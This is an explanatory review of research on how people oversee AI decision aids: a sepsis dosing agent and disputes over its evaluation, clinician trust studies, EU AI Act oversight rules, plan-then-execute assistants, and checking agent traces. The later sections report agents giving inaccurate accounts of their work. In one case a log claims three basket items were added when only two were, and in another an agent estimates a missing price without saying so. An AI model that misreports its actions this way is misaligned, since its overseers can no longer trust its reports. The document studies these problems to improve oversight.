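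Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In the standard treatment described in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors give fluid into a vein until blood pressure stops improving, usually at least 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight. If that is not enough, they start vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Experts still disagree about how to balance the two, and far too much or too little of either can be fatal.

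### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

The AI Clinician is an agent that recommends doses of both treatments. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, developed it from the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at an American teaching hospital. A program turned these records into a policy in five steps:

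1. It divided each record into four-hour steps and collected 48 facts about each, such as the patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results.
2. It sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar cases. Each group is a state.
3. It divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions.
4. It estimated from the records how often each action led from one state to another, and eventually to survival or death.
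5. It calculated the Q-values for a starting policy, switched every state to its highest-valued action, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The agent earns a reward if the patient is alive after 90 days and a penalty if not, so its values run from −100 to 100. It could only compare treatments that doctors had already given, whereas the game-playing agents could try an action and see what happened.

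On average, the agent recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than doctors gave. In a second database, with 79,073 admissions at 128 hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, and the agent would have given them 30% of the time. Patients whose doses came closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate. This does not prove that the recommended doses were better, because a patient who suddenly deteriorates may receive far more vasopressor than the agent recommended and then die of the illness rather than of the difference in dose.

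### Why one dose is hard to judge

A Q-value assumes that the agent will also choose all the later doses. Suppose the agent recommends no extra fluid now because its policy is to raise the vasopressor dose four hours later. With both steps, the patient has a 90% chance of survival. If survival counts as 100 and death as −100, and we ignore discounting, the value is 90 − 10 = 80. Giving fluid now offers an 85% chance whatever happens later, for a value of 70, so the agent holds back the fluid.

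Now suppose the doctor follows this recommendation but leaves the vasopressor dose unchanged four hours later, and the patient's chance of survival is only 75%. The value of holding back the fluid falls to 50, so the doctor would have done better to ignore the agent altogether. A doctor who sees only "no extra fluid" on the screen can't tell that the advice depends on the next step.

The doctor also has to consider which information about the patient the agent uses. The agent recommends the same doses for every patient in the same state, and it accounts for earlier treatment only as far as the current measurements reflect it. If the doctor knows of an important difference between this patient and others in that state, the recommendation may be wrong for this patient even if it is right on average.

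### Scoring a policy on patients it never treated

Testing a bad policy on patients would be dangerous, so researchers first estimate how well a new policy would have done from old records. This is called off-policy evaluation. A common method gives each past patient a weight, w, and averages their outcomes, R:

estimated value = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

The weight is high if the new policy would have been more likely than the doctors to give the doses the patient received. It is zero if the new policy would never have given them.

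By this method, the AI Clinician scored 84.5 in the second database and the doctors scored 56.9. But exact matches become rare over a long stay, and the records average about 14 steps. Even if doctors had an independent 50% chance of choosing the agent's dose at each step, only one patient in 16,384 (2¹⁴) would match throughout. Researchers can also count patients whose treatment was similar to the agent's, but a few patients may still largely determine the result.

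*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which appeared a few months before the AI Clinician paper, had already called all such estimators unreliable for managing sepsis. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how a terrible policy can score well. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients are mildly ill and receive neither drug, and 57 of them survive. The other 40 are severely ill and all receive treatment, and 24 survive. If the score is the percentage who survive minus the percentage who die, the doctors score 81 − 19 = 62. A policy of never treating anyone would leave the severely ill untreated, but those patients get zero weight because their doctors did treat them. The policy is scored only on the 60 mild cases, of whom 95% survived, so it gets 95 − 5 = 90.

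Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised this problem with the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that a policy of giving neither drug usually scored higher than the doctors' treatment. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this score is misleading because it reflects only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same bias explains their agent's score, arguing that the agent would then mostly recommend no drugs, whereas it recommends more vasopressor than doctors give.

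The reply responds well to the suspicion that the agent just learned to withhold treatment, but it does not show that the scoring method is reliable. If the method can rank giving no treatment above intensive care, a high score is weak evidence that any other policy is better than the doctors'. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that off-policy evaluation is "a very difficult problem" and that their estimate might be biased.

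They also argued that the agent was safe because it may choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. Its recommended action made up more than 5% of the doctors' choices in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, doctors chose the recommended action at most 5% of the time. Such a recommendation could be a valuable discovery or an error caused by having few examples, and a doctor at the bedside would struggle to tell which.

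Jeter and colleagues also wanted the system's design to put more emphasis on short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. The reply cites trials in which improving short-term measurements led to worse survival. It concedes that four-hour steps are coarse and that the system was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device. It also notes that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, so their results could not show whether the original ones were reproducible.

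The 2018 paper called the agent's treatment decisions "clinically interpretable" because an analysis of all the recommendations had found that they depended mainly on sensible medical measurements. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues agreed with their critics that this analysis does not explain the recommendation for an individual patient, which is what a doctor has to judge.

### Twenty-four clinicians negotiate with the agent

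In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use it. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, who also make treatment decisions. Each clinician thought aloud while making treatment decisions for four patients taken from real records. For both fluid and vasopressor, they chose to start or increase it, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged.

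The doctors treated the first patient without the agent. For the second, they saw the agent's recommendation in text. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that most influenced which state the patient was placed in. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, showing the agent's score for each and how often doctors had chosen it.

Clinicians rated the agent 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of measurements than with text alone, a significant difference. The chart of alternatives raised the rating by 0.75 points, which was not significant. Clinicians did not follow the agent more with either chart. In each of the three conditions with a recommendation, about 10 of the 24 decisions matched it on both treatments, compared with 8 of 24 when clinicians could not see the recommendation.

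Counting matches reveals little here. For two of the four patients, the agent recommended what most senior doctors chose without it, so a clinician could match the agent while ignoring it. The recordings gave Sivaraman and colleagues a better idea of its influence:

| Pattern | Clinicians | What they did with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own decision every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Accepted some parts and changed, rejected or delayed others |
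| Consider | 3 | Either accepted the whole recommendation or rejected it |
| Trust | 2 | Let it influence at least part of every decision |

Half of the clinicians negotiated. One did not object to a small dose of vasopressor but wanted to give fluid first and add the vasopressor within a couple of hours if the patient did not respond. A simple count would record this as a rejection, even though the clinician might give both treatments before the agent's next four-hour step.

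Many clinicians used treatment to learn about the patient, giving fluid, checking its effect after an hour or two, and then deciding what to do next. Eleven wanted bedside tests whose results the agent did not have, such as an ultrasound scan or raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. Some found the agent's doses odd. One compared 75 millilitres over four hours to "sprinkling water on her"; the standard minimum for a 70-kilogram patient is 2,100 millilitres.

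The chart of measurements could not resolve these doubts, because it showed why the agent had put a patient in a particular state but not why a dose was best for that state or what should follow. One clinician could not see why a low level of urea, a waste product in the blood, would favour fluid over vasopressor, and went against the recommendation. The chart of alternatives let people compare treatments, but it did not show the later doses assumed in each score.

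Because the study has no correct answers, it can't show whether negotiating led to better treatment. Everyone also saw the four conditions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the agent could explain some of the higher ratings.

### Explanations did not move prescriptions further

In a larger experiment, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) measured how much the agent changed the doses that doctors prescribed. For *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, they asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe for 16 of 24 patients. The doctors saw only the medical information for some patients. For the rest, they also saw either what other doctors had prescribed, the AI Clinician's dose, or its dose with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

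The researchers compared each prescription with what doctors gave the same patient without extra information. They counted changes in either direction:

| Extra information | Change in fluid (mL per hour) | Change in vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The changes were significant for both kinds of AI advice but not for other doctors' doses. Adding an explanation made no substantial difference. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely, so the ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour.

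Prescriptions varied less from doctor to doctor when the system suggested a lower dose than doctors usually gave, but varied more when it suggested a higher one, perhaps because some doctors followed the suggestion and others refused. A hospital that bought such a system to standardise treatment could therefore make treatment vary more for some patients.

These results show that the doctors' prescriptions were influenced, but not whether they improved. As with the clinicians who negotiated, there was no agreed best dose to compare the prescriptions with. The explanation was also basic, and some doctors complained that the listed measurements made no physiological sense as reasons for the dose.

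### Resisting unsafe recommendations

The same group then used recommendations that most specialists would recognise as dangerous, which gave them a standard for judging the doctors' responses. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) describe the experiment in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, as do Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*.

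Thirty-eight doctors each assessed six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, they prescribed doses for the next hour, saw a recommendation with four explanations on a large screen, and could then change their prescriptions. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two involved extreme over- or underdosing. Doctors also said whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

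The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones, so their two rates for appropriate reliance were 83% for catching unsafe advice and 71% for accepting safe advice. The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a higher figure for unsafe advice, 92%, because it includes cases in which the doctor didn't stop the treatment but asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors had asked for a senior opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so a request doesn't show that they had noticed the danger. The 29% for safe advice excludes these requests, so it should be compared with the 83%.

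A recommendation could also influence doctors who stopped it. Average vasopressor doses shifted by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and by 0.01 after safe advice. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, which might prevent harm if a senior colleague is available. The nurse tried to change the doctor's mind after half of the unsafe recommendations. In two of these 38 cases, a junior doctor who had stopped the treatment agreed to let it go ahead.

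Eye-tracking glasses recorded where 19 of the doctors looked. On average, their eyes rested on the AI screen 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, almost entirely because they looked more at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but there were too few doctors to establish whether this difference was real. They also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice.

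The doctors may have recognised an extreme dose immediately and had no need to investigate. Subtler errors would probably be harder to catch. The explanations could hardly have helped, because each patient's explanations were the same whether the recommended dose was safe or unsafe. The experiment shows that doctors can reject many dangerous doses without relying on explanations, but it does not test whether a good explanation would help them spot a bad dose.

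Doctors in the simulation made one set of decisions per patient and never saw the results. Festor and colleagues left out later decisions because the number of possible scenarios would have grown exponentially. A test of how doctors judge a sequence of doses would have them treat the same simulated patient over several rounds and would show some of them the agent's planned next doses.

In 2025, Festor and colleagues described these sepsis systems as not yet in clinical use, but other dosing software has reached patients. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* reports that in December 2022 Zhongshan Hospital began using a model that recommends insulin doses and explains them. Insulin doses are easier to check than sepsis doses because a blood-sugar reading soon shows whether a dose was too high or too low.

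### What doctors, hospitals, regulators and patients need

A doctor at the bedside needs to know what the agent would do next and what would change its recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing how the patient's condition might develop under different sequences of treatment, and comparing the value of starting two treatments at the same time against starting one after the other. For the patient in the earlier example, the screen might show "no extra fluid now, provided you raise the vasopressor in four hours". Many doctors would also want evidence from a trial before trusting any single recommendation.

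The hospital has to decide who may use the system and on which patients. Festor and colleagues suggest that junior doctors may need access to senior advice when they use some tools. The hospital also needs records detailed enough to investigate a death. If a doctor gave half the recommended fluid immediately and the vasopressor two hours later, the record needs to show those doses and times rather than just "Recommendation rejected".

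A regulator needs evidence about doctors and the agent working together, since a policy that scores well on old records may do harm if doctors follow only parts of it. Sivaraman and colleagues note that US Food and Drug Administration guidance treats this kind of software as a medical device. They also describe a circular problem in which doctors want a convincing trial before they follow the agent, but a trial can't measure the agent's benefit if doctors don't follow it. Researchers would have to decide before the trial how to count cases where doctors follow the agent's advice only partly or after a delay.

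The choice of reward is a medical and personal question for patients. The AI Clinician is rewarded only for 90-day survival, so it gets the same reward whether a patient recovers fully or survives with severe disabilities. A patient or family may prefer to end intensive treatment, and a policy trained only to prolong survival cannot take this into account. They need a doctor who can explain what the treatment is meant to achieve and change it if the patient wants something else. None of the three studies asked patients or relatives what they would want to know.

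### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes some of these needs legal requirements. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that an independent body must assess before sale. Software that recommends vasopressor doses would almost certainly count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the setting and how independently the system acts. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

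- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires organisations that use such systems, including hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

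A doctor who can refuse a recommended dose may still not understand enough to know when to refuse it. In the simulation, every doctor could stop the treatment, yet they let 17% of the dangerous recommendations through. Doctors can also have a tool for interpreting a system's output and still be left guessing at the reasons for it, as the chart of measurements in Sivaraman and colleagues' study shows. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so the makers and assessors of each system will have to decide what counts as effective oversight and how to test it.

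They have more time to do so than the original law allowed. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices. Before the amendment, the date for AI in these products was 2 August 2027.

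## Language-model assistants that show their plan before acting

The AI Clinician shows a doctor one dose without the later doses that would make it a good choice. Some language-model assistants instead show every planned step before carrying out any of them. The plan is in ordinary language, so almost anyone can read it. However, in an experiment with 248 people, those who read such plans trusted flawed ones as often as sound ones.

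### From a numbered plan to tool calls

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment with an assistant built for everyday tasks such as booking flights. In the first of two stages, the language model writes a numbered plan, whose main steps can have sub-steps. The user can reword, add or delete steps, or split one step into two.

In the second stage, the model turns each main step into a tool call, an instruction to another program such as an alarm clock or a bank's payment system. A call to set an alarm, for example, includes the time and the days. The user sees each call before it runs and can approve it, tell the model in words what to change, or pick a different tool and fill in the details by hand. The user can also have the assistant retry the step after seeing the result. The tools in the experiment only simulated banks and airlines.

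Unlike the formal rules that researchers write for robots, a plan in ordinary language has no fixed meaning. The effect of each step depends on how the model converts it into a call, and the user doesn't see the call until the second stage.

### A plan that reads well and fails

In one task, the user wants to buy 10,000 euros with US dollars and then sell 5,000 US dollars for euros. Shortened, the assistant's plan was:

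1. Log in to the account.
2. Conduct the foreign exchange transactions.
   - 2.1 Buy 10,000 euros.
   - 2.2 Sell 5,000 US dollars.

The plan includes both transactions, with the right amounts and in the right order. But the assistant makes only one tool call for each main step, so it logs in, buys the euros and finishes without selling any dollars. The user can fix this fault in the plan by splitting step 2 so that the sale becomes step 3.

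A bank clerk working from the same plan would have made both transactions. Readers could spot the fault only if they remembered from the tutorial that each main step produces one call.

Three of the other five tasks also went wrong:

| Task | What went wrong | Where the fault lies | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay off a credit card | The plan had no step to look up the full card number from its last five digits | Plan | Add a step |
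| Book a TV repair | The plan ended with a step that matched none of the tools | Plan | Delete the step |
| Plan a trip to Japan | The assistant chose an itinerary that did not fit the request | Execution | Correct the call |

The repair plan's extra step was a harmless-sounding one, to send the user the reservation number. In the researchers' example run, the assistant responded to this step by requesting the repair a second time.

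The plan for the trip was sound, and it included a step asking the user to choose an itinerary, so someone who approved it could reasonably expect to be asked. But when the assistant ran automatically, it usually chose the itinerary itself, got it wrong, and then booked hotels to match.

### Repairs and damage

He and colleagues divided the participants into four groups of 60 to 64. One group could change nothing, one could edit plans, one could correct tool calls, and one could do both. Everyone worked on all six tasks in random order and earned a small bonus for each top-quality plan and each correct result. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, giving a 5 to plans that covered the whole request and included all the necessary details.

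The "after editing" column below gives the average ratings in the two groups that could edit plans. The last four columns show how often the assistant got the correct result.

| Task | Original plan | After editing | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card | 3 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
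| TV repair | 3 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights | 5 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Full involvement gave the highest average, but its 2-percentage-point lead over no involvement could easily be due to chance. People did fix some errors, but they also did damage that roughly cancelled out those fixes in the averages.

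Editing the plan significantly improved results on the currency task, but only about 14 of the 121 people who could edit it got the assistant to make both transactions. People who could only correct tool calls could not succeed, because they couldn't add a missing call once execution had started. On the Japan trip task, correcting calls significantly improved results, but more than three-quarters of the people who could do this still got a wrong result.

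Letting people edit the plan did the clearest damage in the alarm task. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8 in the evening. The original plan was correct. Its three main steps were to set the weekday alarms, cancel Thursday's and set the Thursday evening alarm. People who could edit plans got significantly worse results than people who could not.

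The paper doesn't identify which edits did the harm, but even a sensible one could. For example, a user might merge the last two steps into "Move Thursday's alarm to 8 in the evening". The plan is now shorter and clearer, but one main step needs two calls, so the assistant might cancel the morning alarm and never set the evening one.

Editing significantly lowered the ratings of all three sound plans and of the repair plan. Part of this drop was inevitable, since a plan that already had the top rating could not improve. But the ratings may understate the damage, because He et al. excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans, and only people who could edit plans could have done so.

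The assistant got the wrong result from about a third of the top-quality plans, mostly because it entered a wrong detail in a tool call or failed to produce a valid call.

### Equal trust in sound and flawed plans

Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if a participant trusted a top-quality plan or distrusted any lower-quality plan. Trust was calibrated 50% of the time.

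The two groups that could not edit plans show why, because everyone in them judged the same six plans. The published figures imply that they trusted the three sound plans and the three flawed ones equally often, 87% of the time on average. Their reliance would then have been appropriate for 87% of the sound plans but only 13% of the flawed ones.

Being able to edit plans did not help. The only significant difference was on the alarm task, where people who could edit calibrated their trust less well. Editing a plan resembles debugging and might make people more critical, so He and colleagues had expected the opposite. They think people were misled because the flawed plans were as orderly as the sound ones and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement".

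The measure has a weakness, though, because the researchers asked participants about the outcome but scored the answers against their own rating of the plan. The credit-card plan was flawed, so trusting it counted as a mistake, even though the assistant got the right result 78% of the time without help. Trusting the trip plan counted as correct, although the assistant succeeded at that task only 6% of the time without help.

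The currency plan always failed unless somebody edited it, so it doesn't have this ambiguity. In the groups that could not edit it, 80% to 89% of people trusted it.

The study also can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake. In a pilot test, nine people rated how risky it would be to rely on the assistant for each task. The three tasks the researchers classed as high-risk were also the three with flawed plans, so any effect of risk can't be separated from the effect of the flaws.

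People judged the currency task better after seeing what the assistant did. In the group with no involvement, 11% had distrusted the plan and 48% distrusted the result. The missing sale was probably easier to notice in the result, which contained just a login and a purchase. People who had approved the calls one by one did no better, with 44% distrusting the result. Looking at a single call is a good way to check whether it is right, but it doesn't draw attention to a missing call.

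People who could edit plans were significantly less confident about the planning, and those who could correct the assistant's calls were less confident about the execution. Editing also significantly increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Although involvement lowered people's confidence, it did not make them better at telling which plans to doubt.

### Error rates from an old model

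The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was several generations old by 2026, so its failure rates are out of date. They weren't typical of that model either, because the researchers deliberately chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with sound ones. A current model would probably make both currency transactions without help.

The way people judged the plans may have changed less than the models have. Suppose a newer model writes one flawed plan in 20, and people still trust 87% of plans of either kind. Their calibration score would be:

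0.95 × 0.87 + 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.83

If the assistant improved, the score would rise from 50% to 83%, although people would still catch only 13% of the flawed plans. They would accept far fewer flawed plans in total, but only because of the assistant's improvement. They might also have less practice at finding faults, and the remaining faults might be subtler.

### Changing the plan along the way

One participant in the 2025 experiment said they would rather plan, test, observe the result and then return to the plan. Newer systems let users do this. Researchers use the term "co-planning" for the user and the assistant working out the plan together.

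*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for scientists that puts its plan in the document they are working on. The user can assign each step to the assistant or to themselves, run one step at a time, correct its output, and change the remaining steps in response. In a test, 16 researchers found it significantly easier to steer than a chat assistant with the same language model, GPT-4o. Their ratings of ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly for the two assistants.

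Different comparisons may explain why this result seems to conflict with the extra workload in the 2025 experiment. Feng and colleagues compared two systems that both required some work from the user, while the 2025 experiment compared editing a plan with leaving it alone.

People spent 34% of the session just looking over the assistant's output with Cocoa, against 54% with the chat assistant. Feng and colleagues see this as a shift from passive reading to active steering, but it could also mean that people checked less. The researchers can't tell which, because participants worked on open questions from their own research and the study didn't count the errors participants caught or missed.

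*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft prototype that can browse the web and write code. The user edits and accepts a plan before the assistant starts, and can interrupt it at any time. The assistant asks for approval only when an action might be hard to undo. Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible, and a language model decides the "possibly" cases. Half of the 12 people who tried the system still thought it unnecessary to approve adding something to a shopping basket, but several wanted to approve payments.

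Seven of the 12 participants edited plans to add their own preferences. The 2025 experiment could not measure this benefit because each of its tasks had a fixed correct result. If a user edits a plan to switch to a pizza shop they prefer, no expert can rate that edit as a mistake. But three people complained that the assistant did not follow their changes.

### Which findings have held up

In the newer studies, people again accepted steps they had reason to doubt. Three of the 12 people who used Magentic-UI trusted its output even though they were unsure its procedure was right. One noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it".

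In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), a different He, working with Kim and colleagues, asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair plans that could contain errors. Over sessions lasting from 70 minutes to almost three hours, people came to trust the system's automatic editing features more and checked the results less, which the researchers attribute to fatigue. Both studies are small and describe what people did without measuring how often they accepted a flawed plan.

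Some further evidence suggests that editing a plan is difficult. He, Kim and colleagues gave each person two versions of their system. The basic version allowed simple edits and requests to rewrite the whole plan. The advanced version could also merge or split steps automatically and rewrite only a selected part. People produced slightly better plans with the basic version.

A separate test without human users suggests one reason. The researchers removed a step from plans for solving maths problems and asked a language model to put it back. The answers were correct 86% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but 13% of the time when it saw and rewrote only the selected part. A user who asks for a small change may therefore get a step that doesn't fit the rest of the plan. No newer study has tested whether editing makes good plans worse, because none had a comparison group that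 couldn't edit.

It is also unclear whether user involvement improves results with newer models. Mozannar and colleagues report that help from a simulated user, played by another language model, raised Magentic-UI's success rate on a set of 162 questions from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user had a human-written solution plan for every question, which real users would not have, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of the tasks.

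The finding about calibrated trust is the most important to replicate, but none of these three studies compared how often people accept sound plans with how often they accept flawed ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studies ways of making people think before they accept a plan for a writing task. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans with deliberate errors, such as a misread requirement or incomplete reasoning. A careful reader could find such errors by comparing the plan with the task, whereas the fault in the currency plan depended on a technical rule.

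Research on simple advice suggests that people will not learn how much to trust an assistant from experience alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who did not learn the right answers were as likely to be persuaded by a language model that had been wrong four times in a row as by one that had been right four times. People reading an assistant's plan get no feedback on whether it is right before the assistant acts. Even afterwards, a confirmation that a flight is booked does not show whether it is the right flight.

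## Computer-use and coding agents: checking work after the fact

An agent that browses the web or writes software can take dozens of steps while its user does something else. The user then has to decide whether to accept the finished result. By then it is too late to edit the plan, but the user has more evidence to judge by, because the agent leaves a trace of what it did. In small studies of one such agent, people using its trace still accepted nearly half of the wrong results, and a new interface sped up checking but did not help them catch more wrong results.

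### What a trace contains

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype that asks for approval before actions that might be hard to undo. One side of its screen shows the user's request, the planned steps, a description of each action with the agent's reason for it, and, at the end, a final answer. The user can collapse the actions under a planned step into a short summary. The other side shows the browser live while the agent works. It also stores screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens its screenshot.

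The written parts of the trace are weaker evidence than the screenshots. The agent's stated reasons may not match what drove its actions, and its reports of results can be wrong. One participant asked for a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

### How long the tasks have become

Longer tasks leave people more to check. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit AI testing organisation METR, tracks how long a task AI agents can manage. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released the two models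 nine months apart in 2025.

The figures are imprecise. In March 2026, METR fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, enough to turn 320 minutes into 256. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the results are becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models master more of the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

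A five-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster at the tasks they complete. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the horizon does not cover every kind of work. The people whose completion times METR used were new to the project, as a freelancer would be.

METR scores its tasks by clear criteria that a program can check, but a user who delegates ordinary work often has to judge the result personally. If an agent fails half of the tasks that take a person five hours, and the only sure check is to redo the task, then checking takes five hours and the user saves no time.

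People rarely leave agents to work alone for anywhere near that long. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. But the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

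### Sixteen wrong results out of 31

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with AI agents. In the first, participants ran three tasks in Magentic-UI at the same time. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, these were the results of person and agent together:

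| Task | Attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a basket | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the saving from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Results on the recipe task were worse than they appear in the table. Only one list was fully correct. Three others were reasonable but incomplete, and in one case the participant noticed an error and thought it acceptable.

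The aquarium task asked how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save with annual passes on four visits in a year. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth ticket price, so it estimated one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer.

Some invented prices show why the estimate is easy to miss. Suppose an adult ticket costs $40, the toddler goes free, and the family's passes cost $300. If the agent guesses $30 for the youth ticket, it calculates:

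4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 300 = 140

If the real youth price is $22, the family saves only $108. The agent's arithmetic is correct, so checking it won't reveal the error. A reviewer has to find the one line where the agent mentions an estimate, or notice that no screenshot shows a youth ticket.

The question also left choices open. Ticket prices changed from day to day. Of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Prices also depended on where the family lived, and only two people noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted such default choices as correct unless the participant had asked for something else, so more results would have counted as wrong under a stricter standard.

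This study and the test of Magentic-UI by Mozannar and colleagues probably drew on the same 12 people, because both papers quote a participant who decided to trust an unofficial source for aquarium prices. They should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

### Three ways to summarise a trace

Nine of the 12 participants found parts of the trace wordy, repetitive or hard to understand. For the second study, the researchers therefore made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary explained the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

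The 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the results of finished tasks were correct. They could also open the full trace. For each kind of summary, two results were wrong and one was correct.

| Summary | Wrong results judged correctly | Correct results judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
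| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The percentages for wrong results correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 answers. For some tasks, the researchers also accepted the answer that there was too little information to tell. Each kind of summary came with its own tasks, so the flowchart's two errors may have been the hardest to spot. People took longest to use the specification, which might also have given them more chance to find a problem.

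### A reasonable process as a reason to accept a wrong answer

When people accepted a wrong result, they often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. Half of the participants gave this reason at least once. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they could have followed a similar one. Another thought it logical that the agent had visited a website and then its directory of people.

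A sensible process is some evidence that the result is right, since an agent that looks in the wrong place is unlikely to find the right answer. But one of the steps can still go wrong. Anyone working out the aquarium saving would look up the prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of these steps would look the same whether the agent had found the youth price or guessed it. A reader who would have used the same method may take the chart as confirmation of the answer, much as people took an orderly plan as a sign that it would work.

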